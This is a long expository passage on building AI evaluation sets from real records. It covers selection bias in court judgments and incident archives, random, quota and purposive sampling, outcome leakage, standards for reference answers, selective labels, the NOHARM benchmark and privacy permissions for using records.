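Most people with a legal grievance never file a claim, and most of those who file one settle before a judge decides it. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained which disputes are left in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), which became the standard account of the problem. In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning. A trial costs more than a settlement, so both sides gain from settling unless they disagree enough about the likely result. They go to trial only if

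*p* − *q* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *p* is the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance, *q* is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *C* is what a trial would cost the two sides together, *S* is what settling would cost them, and *J* is the sum that the court would award.

Suppose the award would be $100,000, a trial would cost each side $15,000, and settling is free. The case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's. In a strong case, the plaintiff might estimate that chance at 98% and the defendant at 90%. The plaintiff would accept anything above $83,000 and the defendant would pay up to $105,000, so they settle. In a close case, the estimates might be 65% and 30%. The plaintiff wants at least $50,000 and the defendant will pay at most $45,000, so a judge has to decide.

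Gaps that wide arise mainly in close cases, because both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning near 100% in a very strong case and near 0% in a very weak one. The disputes that reach judgment are therefore mostly ones that either side could win. Priest and Klein concluded that, as the two sides' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiff's success rate at trial approaches 50%, whatever the share of strong claims among all disputes.

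That conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that both sides have equally good information, make independent errors, have the same amount at stake and care only about the expected sum of money. A hospital that fears for its reputation has more to lose from a malpractice verdict than the patient has to gain. It will settle more of the cases it expects to lose, and plaintiffs will then win fewer than half of those that go to trial. Steven Shavell showed in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) that when one side knows something the other does not, the model no longer predicts any particular success rate. The 50% figure is therefore fragile, but the claim that litigated disputes are an unrepresentative sample is much safer, because in Shavell's account, too, the strength of a case affects whether it settles.

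A test set of court judgments therefore probably contains too many close calls. A model may do better than its score on such a set when it advises ordinary clients, many of whom have a clearly good or clearly hopeless claim. The plaintiffs' win rate in the set is also no guide to the next client's chances.

American federal appeals courts add a filter. Judges generally mark an opinion for publication when it establishes, changes or clarifies a legal rule, and they leave most opinions unpublished, though legal databases carry many of those too. A builder who takes only published opinions gets a set full of new legal questions. Adding unpublished ones brings in more routine applications of established law, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work, but it doesn't bring back the disputes that ended in settlement. A better sampling frame for everyday advice would be the intake log of a law firm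 or legal aid clinic, which also lists people whom a lawyer sent away after one meeting. Builders probably use court opinions because they are public, while intake logs are confidential.

### Incident reports

Incident archives miss many cases when someone has to decide whether to file a report. A researcher has to start from the people who might have been harmed, rather than the reports, to measure this loss. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) did this for *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025). An earlier review had found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2018. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reports or other monitoring systems had captured these events.

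Hospitals gave information on 266 of the patient harm events, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). They had failed to capture 49% of these, and another 16% were unclear, which leaves 94 that they had definitely captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 to outside authorities and reported five. Someone building an evaluation from the authorities' files would therefore have fewer than 2% of the 266 events.

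The events missing from an archive differ from those that were reported. Staff had not regarded 46% of the missing events as harm, according to TechTarget, so an archive of reports partly reflects what each hospital's staff consider harm. Hospitals missed 73% of the events connected with surgery or other procedures, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events and other hospitals missed 46%, which complicates building a test because researchers often work at teaching hospitals and use their records.

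Definitions can't explain every gap in reporting. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay, though an injury as serious as a broken hip is hard to mistake for something harmless.

Aviation has a much larger archive of voluntary reports, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. It received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can avoid a fine or licence suspension by filing a report within ten days, if the event was not a crime or an accident and the regulator has found no violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The archive is therefore likely to contain many honest slips that people noticed, but fewer deliberate violations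 and fewer mistakes that the crew never noticed.

NASA's analysts make a further selection. They combine reports about the same event, choose which ones to analyse in detail for the public database, and destroy the originals to protect the people who sent them. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports. The entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, warns that people often treat the reports as a statistically valid dataset, which they are not. A test builder can use the reports to find realistic hazards and see how pilots describe them, but the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how often it occurs.

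### Random, quota and purposive samples

Once the builder knows what the archive contains, there are three common ways to choose from it.

| Method | How the builder chooses | What the score can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance, from a complete list | Performance over the whole list, with a margin of error | Few or no rare cases |
| Quota | A fixed number of places for each category | Performance by category | The mix is controlled only for the features that have quotas |
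| Purposive | By hand or by rule, for a stated feature | Whether and how a model fails on cases with that feature | No error rate for a wider population |

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that statistically valid conclusions about a population require probability sampling, in which cases are selected by a chance mechanism the researcher has specified. The simplest form, simple random sampling, gives every possible set of a given size the same chance of selection. The conclusions apply only to the population listed in the sampling frame, so even a random sample of court judgments leaves out disputes that settled.

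If 1% of the records concern a dangerous condition, 300 random cases will contain three of them on average, and there is a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that they will contain none. Three cases are also too few to estimate a model's error rate reliably, because a model that gets 63% of such cases wrong would still get all three right about one time in twenty. To collect 30 such cases at random, the builder would need about 3,000 records.

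Quotas solve this by reserving places in the sample for each category of case. Kopka and colleagues set quotas by type of complaint but not by urgency, so their sample included only two emergencies. Quotas can also introduce a hidden bias if the builder fills each category with whichever cases are easiest to find.

If the builder knows how many records each category contains, they can draw a stratified sample by picking records at random within each category, and they can take as many from each as they like. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 files, of which 100 are urgent. The builder draws 50 urgent files and 250 others, and a model errs on ten files in each group. The raw error rate is 20 out of 300, or 6.7%. The model was wrong on 20% of the urgent files and 4% of the others, so weighting each rate by its group's share of the archive gives an overall estimate of 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 4% =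 4.2%. The builder gets a usable figure for urgent files and an unbiased one for the archive. Weighting is harder when the cases come from more than one source.

If a builder draws notes at random from a clinical archive, each draw is forty times as likely to pick a patient with forty notes as a patient with one, and patients with many notes tend to be sicker. A builder who wants the sample to represent patients should draw patients first and then pick one decision point for each.

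### Condensing 3.2 million assessments into 514 vignettes

The German on-call study, dated November 2026, aims to represent the breadth of a very large archive in a set of cases small enough for doctors to read. People in Germany contact the on-call service by telephone on 116117, online or at shared desks in hospitals when they have a medical problem that feels urgent but not immediately life-threatening. Software asks them or a member of staff a series of questions, then recommends how soon they need care and where to get it.

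The researchers started with all 3,166,727 assessments from November 2023 to October 2024, a full year, so that the data would include both winter colds and summer injuries. They then drew a simple random sample of 50,000 because the computing time and memory needed for the next step grow with the square of the number of records.

They then turned each questionnaire into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program started with each assessment in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. The researchers stopped the merging at 593 clusters. They left the software's urgency recommendation out of the data for this step, which let them use it afterwards to check whether the groups made medical sense.

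They kept the 498 of these clusters that had at least 30 assessments. They made an exception for 16 smaller clusters that consisted entirely of emergencies, because a mistake in those cases would be serious. Together, the 514 clusters covered 48,400 assessments, or 96.8% of the sample.

To create one representative case for each cluster, the program started with the real assessment nearest the cluster's centre and changed some of its answers to bring it closer to the centre, using only answers that occurred in the cluster. It then added answers to further questions as long as the case stayed near the centre. GPT-4.1 rewrote the result as a short vignette. Each vignette was weighted by the number of assessments in its cluster, so a model's error on a vignette from a cluster of 484 would count as an error on 1% of the covered contacts.

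As far as the researchers know, nobody had weighted vignettes this way before. But the weighted set differs from the sample it came from, as these percentages show.

| Characteristic | Sample | Weighted vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 57.4 | 70.9 |
| Aged 14–49 | 39.6 | 47.6 |
| Aged 9–13 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Emergency | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Care as soon as possible | 43.9 | 50.5 |
| Care not required within 24 hours | 14.0 | 7.7 |

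The cause is the rule of one vignette per cluster. If 57 of the 100 people in a cluster are women, the vignette will probably describe a woman, who then also represents the 43 men. The same happens with age and urgency. The researchers switched the patient's sex in every vignette without sex-specific content, and the software's recommendation changed in only three, all about urinary complaints. This is reassuring for that software but is weak evidence about a language model, which may react to a patient's sex in other ways.

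The distortion in urgency is more serious for a test of triage. The study's figures imply that about 29% of the covered assessments had an urgency recommendation that differed from the most common one in their cluster. A model could judge the vignette correctly and be wrong about those people, yet its answer would count as correct for the whole cluster under the weighting.

Only 126 of the 514 representative cases are unaltered real assessments. The other 388 are composites, and the researchers acknowledge that some may combine features that seldom occur together in one patient. Representative design is supposed to preserve the combinations that occur naturally. The cases also have an average of 4.3 more answered questions than the typical assessment in their cluster, so they have fewer of the information gaps that make real contacts difficult.

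In a preliminary review, medical experts found contradictory timelines in some vignettes and missing details in others, such as how an accident happened. The researchers plan to have physicians revise all the vignettes and to have five experts agree on the right urgency for each. Until then, the set has no expert reference answers and is best described as a promising draft.

The vignettes also leave out some rare problems. They include 101 of the 121 symptoms in the software, and each of the other 20 occurred in fewer than 0.5% of the sampled assessments. A symptom just under that limit would still come up almost 16,000 times a year. The vignettes also exclude people who called an ambulance directly or never sought help, as would any set drawn from an archive that begins with a phone call to this service.

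A simple random sample of 514 real assessments would have given a better estimate of overall accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, and the sample would not systematically over-represent women or urgent cases. But a presentation with 30 assessments in the sample of 50,000 would have about a 27% chance of appearing, whereas the clustering method produces a vignette for it if those assessments form their own cluster.

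A builder can combine the two aims by drawing one real assessment at random from each cluster and giving it the cluster's weight. On average, this would reproduce the true mix of sex, age and urgency among the covered contacts, and no case would be a mixture of several patients. Some draws would be odd, and the builder would have to protect the patients' privacy.

### Cases chosen because someone failed

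Some builders deliberately select cases where something went wrong instead of trying to represent a population. The Swedish study *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* started with 146 reports about advice or triage, filed with the national health inspectorate between 2010 and 2021. The researchers excluded 77 before testing, mostly because the reports contained too little information. They also removed patients with extremely atypical symptoms because they judged that no triage system could have prevented those errors. Seven physicians entered the remaining 69 cases into the symptom checker, and the researchers then dropped five more as too vague. The symptom checker's 91% accuracy is based on the remaining 64 cases, or 44% of the original reports.

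The researchers acknowledge that removing the most atypical patients raises the score. They defend the choice by pointing out that invented vignettes don't contain such patients either. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers invented vignettes, but real failures are useful mainly because they include cases nobody would have thought to invent.

The high share of urgent cases also makes the result look better than it should. Of the 64 cases, 46 called for immediate care, because people rarely report a triage error that sent someone to hospital too soon. A program that answered "immediate" every time would have been right in 75% of the trials. It would also have scored 100% on the study's measure of safety, which counts any answer that is urgent enough, while the symptom checker scored 94%. A high safety score could therefore reflect either good judgment or excessive caution, although the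 symptom checker recommended too much urgency in only nine of 390 trials.

Cases that people got wrong may not be hard for software. An earlier study of malpractice claims about Sweden's telephone advice line found that nurses erred mainly by not following the triage protocol and not listening to the caller. The symptom checker's rules come from that protocol, which was also the standard for scoring its answers. A rule-based program always asks the next question, so the cases nurses got wrong are a weak test of it. They could be a harder test for a language model, which isn't guaranteed to ask every question.

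In two of the study's cases, the symptom checker recommended too little urgency in most trials because gaps in its medical content kept it from asking certain questions. In two others, both about children who were very thirsty or urinating a lot, all seven physicians got a less urgent answer than the protocol required because the developers had deliberately relaxed the rule for children without other warning signs. The developers can fix the gaps and reconsider the rule without knowing how often such children appear.

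Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) chose the cases in *ClinEdge* for difficulty in advance. The benchmark has 32 cases from real patients, mostly in orthopaedics and radiology. Each had to contain a feature that experienced clinicians expected to mislead a model, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss or a history that conflicts with the X-ray. Six clinical scenarios appear twice, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open-ended one. Seven AI systems produced 224 responses, of which 47 passed. The best systems passed eight cases and the worst five, a difference that chance could easily explain.

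Sharma and colleagues found that all seven systems failed the same 11 cases, often by missing the same thing, and concluded that asking a second company's system does not really provide a second opinion. Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. First, they compare the systems' 74.4% agreement with the 66.8% expected if failures were independent, but the second figure assumes that all the cases are equally hard. When some cases are much harder than others, even unrelated systems tend to fail on the same ones. Second, several of the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions came from answers that systems had already given, which makes it more likely that several systems will pick the same wrong option. The study had no comparison group of doctors, so it can't show whether these cases mislead models more than people.

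The individual failures are still useful. If all seven systems miss the same hidden fracture on a hip X-ray, a hospital has good reason to check that weakness before using any of them. But Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the failure rates as everyday error rates. The effect on a clinic's overall error rate depends on how common such difficult cases are. If they made up 1% of its patients, a failure rate of 79% on them would add 0.8 percentage points to the overall error rate. If they made up 10%, it would add 7.9 points. To find out which is closer, someone would have to take a random sample of the clinic's patients and count how many have the features that make these cases difficult.

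## Turning a record into a case with a defensible answer

A record from an archive is not yet a test case. It contains no question for the model, it usually contains the answer, and that answer may be wrong. Suppose the record belongs to a woman who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Her file has a triage note, a doctor's first assessment, blood results, a scan report, an operation note and a discharge summary with the heading "Acute appendicitis". To make a case from it, the builder goes through six steps:

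1. Fix the decision point, for example the moment when the doctor has the blood results and must decide whether to order a scan.
2. Remove everything that anyone wrote or learned after that moment.
3. Check that what remains supports a judgment. A specialist who hasn't seen the rest of the file reads it and reports whether they could decide, or what they would have to ask first.
4. Write the question. "What should happen next?" leaves the problem open, whereas "Does she need surgery for appendicitis?" gives most of it away.
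5. Establish the reference answer, including any alternatives that a competent professional would accept.
6. Have experts who took no part in the earlier steps approve the material, the question and the answer together.

The builder should keep to this order, because someone who settles the answer first is likely to keep the details that support it and trim the others. A report on the test should also state the decision point at which the record was cut. Scores are hard to interpret without it, because the same model can do much better on the same patients later in their stay, as happened in the Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues.

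### How the answer leaks into medical records

Outcome leakage occurs when a case contains information from after the decision point that reveals the answer. In a hospital file, the diagnosis can appear in the title of a note, in the reason for an order ("CT to confirm appendicitis") and in the discharge summary. Deleting the word "appendicitis" leaves subtler clues, such as an instruction to keep the patient fasting, which suggests that a surgeon expects to operate.

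A treatment listed in a record can leak the answer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who has started them already suspects the condition. The length of a record can also leak the answer. If the builder cuts the files of patients with sepsis when the sepsis began but keeps everyone else's whole hospital stay, any sign of an approaching discharge identifies a patient who never had it.

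Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much a single leaking field can inflate a result. Using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the database that Hager and colleagues used, they trained three standard prediction models to identify patients who would die in hospital. The models saw only the billing codes for each patient's diagnoses, which staff finalise after discharge. When comparing a random patient who died with a random patient who survived, the models gave the higher risk to the one who died about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

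Codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the most informative. A code for a superficial injury to the cornea also helped one model, possibly because clinicians document minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. Deleting every mention of death would not have removed that clue.

The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues examined 100 frequently cited prediction studies on MIMIC data and found that 92 predicted something about the current admission. Of those, 37 (40.2%) used diagnostic codes from the same admission as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against it. Most of these studies did not use language models, but a language model could use a code such as "brain death" just as easily.

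Ramadan and colleagues advise researchers to fix the prediction time first and then include only what the record system had stored by then. Other timestamps can mislead, because a doctor may open a note at 9 a.m. and finish it at 5 p.m. Even the flag that marks a condition as present on admission is unreliable for this purpose, because staff add it after assigning the codes.

Their experiment also suggests that test builders can check for leaks by giving a model only the parts of a case that shouldn't reveal the answer, such as the note titles or the question. If the model still does much better than chance, those parts contain clues to the answer.

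Some builders discard records that reveal the diagnosis. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, collected orthopaedic cases from eight Chinese hospitals and excluded any record that contained an explicit diagnostic conclusion, lacked essential images or closely resembled others, which left 203 cases. Excluding records is safer than deleting phrases from them, but it may remove the patients whose diagnosis was obvious from the start. The diagnosis may also still have been revealed to models that couldn't process images, because they received the radiologist's report instead, and a report may name the injury that the other models had to find for themselves.

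### Judgments and incident reports

Leakage is harder to remove from a court judgment, because the court wrote all of it after reaching its decision. Judgments usually set out the facts, then the legal reasoning, then the ruling. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) gave models only the facts and asked for the outcome. Court clerks had estimated that, outside criminal law, the reasoning takes about 85% of the drafting time and the facts about 10%, so a model that required the reasoning as input would be useful only after most of the drafting was done.

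This cut removes the most obvious leak, but the court also chose which facts to include and may have left out those that turned out not to matter. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* notes that the facts become more general and condensed at higher levels of appeal, which gives the court's selection even more influence.

Before the ruling, the parties have evidence and rival accounts of what happened, but no findings of fact from the court. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that the judge usually settles the legal facts only on reaching judgment. It therefore treats predicting those facts as a separate task from applying the law to them.

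In *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and concluded that only about 7% actually did. Many of the others used the text of the final judgment with the verdict still in it, according to the summary in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024). The few papers that did predict outcomes reported much lower accuracy. Differences between courts and datasets may explain part of the gap, but high accuracy in this literature is poor evidence that a model can forecast a case.

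A builder who wants to test legal judgment should start from documents that existed before the ruling, such as the complaint, the defence, the exhibits and the parties' written arguments. Each side wrote its documents to persuade, so they are also one-sided in ways a lawyer has to see through.

Someone who writes an incident report also knows the outcome. A nurse who discovers she gave the wrong drug will write that the two vials looked alike, but she will probably leave out the other patients she was watching and the dozen vials she read correctly that morning. These omissions make the cause much easier to spot in the report than it was on the ward, and cutting the final paragraph about the harm doesn't change that.

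Prescriptions, equipment logs and radio recordings made before the event are better material, if they survive. The builder should also include cases where nothing went wrong, because a model given only incidents can learn to look for a disaster in every case.

### Gaps and copied text

Records also leave out some of what happened before the decision point. John Peabody and colleagues measured these gaps for *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000). They sent actors, known as standardised patients, to two outpatient clinics, where doctors had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. After each visit, the actor reported what the doctor had done. The researchers also scored the visit's medical record and had doctors answer vignettes that matched the actors' cases.

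Twenty doctors were each scored on eight cases, giving 160 scores for each method. The doctors met 76.2% of the quality criteria according to the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% according to the records. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) reports the same order in a later study of 116 doctors, with scores of 73%, 68% and 63%. UCSF also reported a related study in which only 27% of secondary diagnoses were correctly noted in the records.

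*How well does chart abstraction measure quality?* (Luck, Peabody and colleagues, 2000) compared records with the actors' checklists action by action. The records contained 70% of the necessary actions the actors reported, and 19% of the actions they did not report. The actors may have missed some of those, but doctors also fill notes from templates and copy text from earlier visits.

Copied text can put old findings into a new note. "Lungs clear" may come from an examination three visits ago, and two medication lists may disagree because someone updated only one. If the doctor on duty had to work with these contradictions, a realistic case should keep them. But the builder shouldn't base the reference answer on an entry that may be out of date.

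The studies by Peabody and colleagues concern records as evidence of what a doctor did. They don't show that vignettes are better material for testing AI, because the standard of comparison was also a written case, performed by an actor. For a test builder, the studies suggest that an action missing from the record may still have happened, and that the doctor probably had information the model won't have.

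Agreement between average scores can also hide large differences for individual doctors. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* compared how the same providers in seven Chinese provinces treated computer-based patients and actors posing as patients. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.37 for history-taking, 0.27 for physical examination and −0.03 for tests. The researchers could match only 146 computer-based scores with the 720 actor visits, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, an expert's written answer to a case is probably a better guide to what they consider good practice than to what they do in daily work.

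### Three standards for the reference answer

A builder can score the model's answer against the decision in the record, what happened later, or the opinion of experts who review the case.

| Standard | What a high score shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decision | The model decides as the professionals did | It rewards the model for repeating their mistakes |
| Later outcome | The model predicts what happened | Chance affects outcomes, and some stay unobserved |
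| Expert review | The model does what reviewers consider right | Reviewers disagree, share local habits and may know the outcome |

The recorded decision is the easiest answer to obtain because it is already in the file, which makes very large tests possible. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models with the urgency levels that physicians at a Greek hospital had assigned to 39,375 patients. The best models matched the physicians 61.7% of the time.

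Each mismatch could be the model's mistake or the physician's. If the physicians had assigned the correct level to 85% of patients, a model that was always right would score 85%, and a model that copied all their mistakes would score 100%. The large sample makes the agreement rate precise but doesn't correct for the physicians' mistakes.

A professional may also have had a reason for a decision that has nothing to do with good judgment. A doctor may skip a scan because the machine is broken, and a lawyer may accept a poor settlement because the client needs money by Friday. In other cases the professional was wrong. Hospitals use electronic triggers, which are rules that flag the records of patients at higher risk of harm, to look for diagnoses that doctors could have made but didn't. According to *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, experts typically still have to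 spend a lot of time reading the records to find them.

Billing codes are an even weaker form of this standard. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that staff may record too few or too many conditions, and that a code may stand for a disease the doctors only considered.

The later outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the decision, but it can make a good decision look bad. If a doctor sensibly sends home 100 patients who each have a 1% risk of a heart attack, on average one of them will have one. Scoring by outcome would count that discharge as an error, although it was as sensible as the other 99.

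The outcome in the database may also be a poor substitute for what people care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls such substitutes proxy labels and cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm for allocating extra care. The algorithm measured patients' need by their expected costs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

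Expert reviewers can judge whether a decision was reasonable given what the professional knew, provided they don't know how it turned out. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases of patients who had come to harm. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. Reviewers should therefore see only the material that the model will see.

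Experts should also answer before seeing anyone else's answer. In the orthopaedic benchmark, one expert wrote the diagnosis and treatment plan, a second reviewed them, and the two settled disagreements by discussion. This catches slips, but a reviewer who has already seen a colleague's plan is likely to accept one they wouldn't have proposed.

Many cases need more than one standard. A pathologist's report on the appendix of the woman with abdominal pain is better evidence of what disease she has than a panel's opinion of her blood results. But the report can't show whether ordering a scan was the right choice, because a scan may be right even for a patient who turns out to be healthy.

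### Outcomes that nobody observed

Sometimes a record lacks an outcome because the professional didn't make the choice that would have revealed it. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term that *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

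Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applications. An AI system would have approved 500 of those 600, and 25 of those 500 borrowers defaulted. It would also have approved 100 of the 400 applicants the officers refused. Nobody knows whether those 100 would have repaid, so the default rate among the system's 600 approvals could be anywhere from 4.2% (25 out of 600) to 20.8% (125 out of 600).

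Comparing the system with the officers is even harder. If all 100 would have defaulted, the officers were right about every one of them and the system was wrong. If all would have repaid, it is the other way round. The 100 make up 10% of applications, so they could put either side ahead by 10 percentage points, a range of 20. D'Amour gives the width of this range in general as

(1 + *ℓ*) × Pr(the officer refuses and the system approves)

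where *ℓ* is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of lending to one who defaults. With equal costs, *ℓ* is 1 and the formula gives 2 × 10% = 20%. Collecting more files of the same kind does not shrink this range.

A builder can use the results of approved applicants with similar files to estimate how refused applicants would have done, but only if the officers refused people for reasons that appear in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) stresses that the decision-maker may have seen something the record doesn't contain, such as an applicant's evasive answers in an interview. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when every officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, there are no approved ones to compare. A trial that randomly assigns applications to officers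 who follow different rules can narrow the range of possible results, because one group will approve some applicants of a kind that the other refuses.

The problem also affects which cases enter a test set. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes child maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome becomes known only if a worker decides that a call needs a response. A builder who kept only calls with known outcomes would exclude every call that workers dismissed, and couldn't test whether a model would recognise the dismissed calls that needed a response. Dismissed calls can stay in the set if experts supply the reference answers.

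### How Wu and colleagues built their hundred cases

To build NOHARM, Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care from 2023 and 2024. Each consisted of a doctor's question and a specialist's reply, with a natural decision point between the two.

The researchers chose ten of the specialties that doctors consulted most. Three physicians then drew consultations at random and looked in each specialty for 10 to 20 that had enough detail and clinical significance, which gave 149 candidates. Because of these criteria, the candidates were not a random sample. Messages too brief to interpret and questions of little consequence were less likely to be included, however common they are in practice.

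Next, physicians turned the candidates into reconstructed cases by adding, removing or altering details such as past illnesses and medication lists. They did this to protect privacy, but irrelevant details are also what make a real message distracting. The physicians therefore introduced some of the distractions in the finished cases.

Specialists then reviewed each case and its recommendations. In 61% of cases, this review added missing details to the case or made small changes to the recommendations, such as an extra test or an acceptable alternative. Wu and colleagues give only the combined figure, so it isn't clear how many cases had each kind of change. Some changes removed habits specific to one hospital, so a change doesn't always mean the original specialist was wrong. But if the builders had used the recorded replies unchanged, many reference answers would have been narrower than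 they should be.

A case entered the benchmark only if all its specialist reviewers independently approved both the case and the recommendations. This makes the answers easier to defend, but it tends to exclude consultations on which good specialists disagree. The final set has ten cases per specialty, so an allergy case counts as much as a cardiology case regardless of how many questions each department gets.

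In a separate process, eight language models proposed 17,278 appropriate and inappropriate actions for the rubric. A physician merged duplicates with the help of two models, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Physicians checked that each was plausible. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, 3 or less means a doctor should not, and anything in between is uncertain.

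The raters agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, meaning that their three ratings were no more than two points apart. Three people choosing numbers at random would manage this about 19% of the time, so chance alone doesn't explain the agreement. But the figure excludes the uncertain actions, where disagreement is most likely. It also counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement, although on this scale they correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm if a doctor omits the action. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by counting an error as severe only when all three raters did.

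Because the rubric starts from the models' suggestions, it may also lack a useful action that none of the eight models suggested. A tested model would then lose no points for omitting that action.

The three physicians selected cases for detail and significance, so the cases are not a random sample of Stanford's consultations. They are also no longer real documents, because the physicians rewrote them and the researchers filled in information missing from some of the originals. The clinical problems still come from practice, which is an advantage over invented ones. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the scores as rates of clinical events.

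They also acknowledge that the added details may have raised the scores of both models and doctors. They included the details because specialists who answer such messages can often look in the patient's chart, while a model in this test gets only the text of the case. That is a good reason, but the additions weaken their claim that the cases lack context in the same way the originals did.

### Whether to repair a record

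One argument for leaving records as they are is that professionals have to cope with bad ones. A model shows good judgment when it notices that a temperature is missing and asks for it, and a builder who fills in the temperature can no longer observe this. Repairs can also hint at the answer, because specialists tend to add the details that matter to their recommendation. A newly added kidney result, for example, suggests that the answer involves the kidneys.

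The argument for repair is that an untouched record can be an unfair test. The professional may have seen the patient, opened the rest of the chart or phoned a colleague. If the model has none of that information, its errors partly reflect what the builder failed to supply. Experts who review the case may also disagree simply because they fill the gaps differently, which leaves the case without a defensible answer.

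A builder can resolve much of this conflict by asking whether the professional had the missing detail when making the decision. If the temperature was elsewhere in the chart, adding it restores the situation the doctor faced. If nobody had taken the temperature, adding one makes the case easier than the real one, so the builder should leave the gap and accept "take her temperature first" as a correct answer.

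How much to repair beyond that depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate how well a model will perform in use, the builder should restore only what the professional had and keep contradictions, irrelevant details and gaps. To check a defined skill, such as adjusting a dose for kidney failure, the builder should repair freely, because a missing kidney result would make the question impossible to answer. A test for rare, dangerous failures can justify substantial repairs, since a case with a few invented details is more useful than no case. To check whether a model has picked up its generator's habits, people should make the repairs, because a generator could put those habits back into the case.

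When the purpose is mixed, the builder can keep some cases both with and without the repairs and run the model on each version. The difference in scores estimates how much the repairs helped. Wu and colleagues do not report this estimate for the details they added.

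## Removing identities and obtaining the right to use records

The physicians who rewrote the NOHARM consultations changed details to protect the patients' privacy. How far such changes need to go depends on what the builder wants to do with the record. Three questions need separate answers:

- May the tester hold the record?
- May the tester send it to the company that runs the model?
- May the tester publish it so that others can repeat the test?

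Researchers can have permission to use a set of notes in one way but not another. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested de-identification software on 100 notes about children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. The researchers had ethics approval to work with the original notes, including names. They could also use hosted models, which run on a provider's computers, because their contract with the cloud service barred it from keeping the text or training on it. But they cannot publish the notes or even share them on request.

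Many testers have to answer no to the second question. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, points out that hospital policies and data use agreements often forbid sending notes to hosted models. A data use agreement is a contract that sets out what the recipient of a dataset may do with it. Burkin used one workstation to run every model that read the notes, and the AI assistant that helped write the software received only counts and rates. Burkin published instructions for rebuilding the main test set rather than the set itself, so anyone with approved access to the underlying hospital notes can produce an identical copy.

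A tester in this position can run open models locally or ask the hospital and the provider for a contract like the one in Houston. Running only open models, as Hager and colleagues had to, leaves out the leading commercial models, which a buyer may want to compare.

Records can also be published with different levels of access. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, distinguish open downloads, controlled access after a committee approves an application, and enclaves, which are secure systems where researchers can analyse data but not take it out. An enclave may protect patients best, but it is awkward for testing models because the model has to run inside it, and a company may not want to install a closed model on someone else's system.

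### Health privacy rules in the United States and Europe

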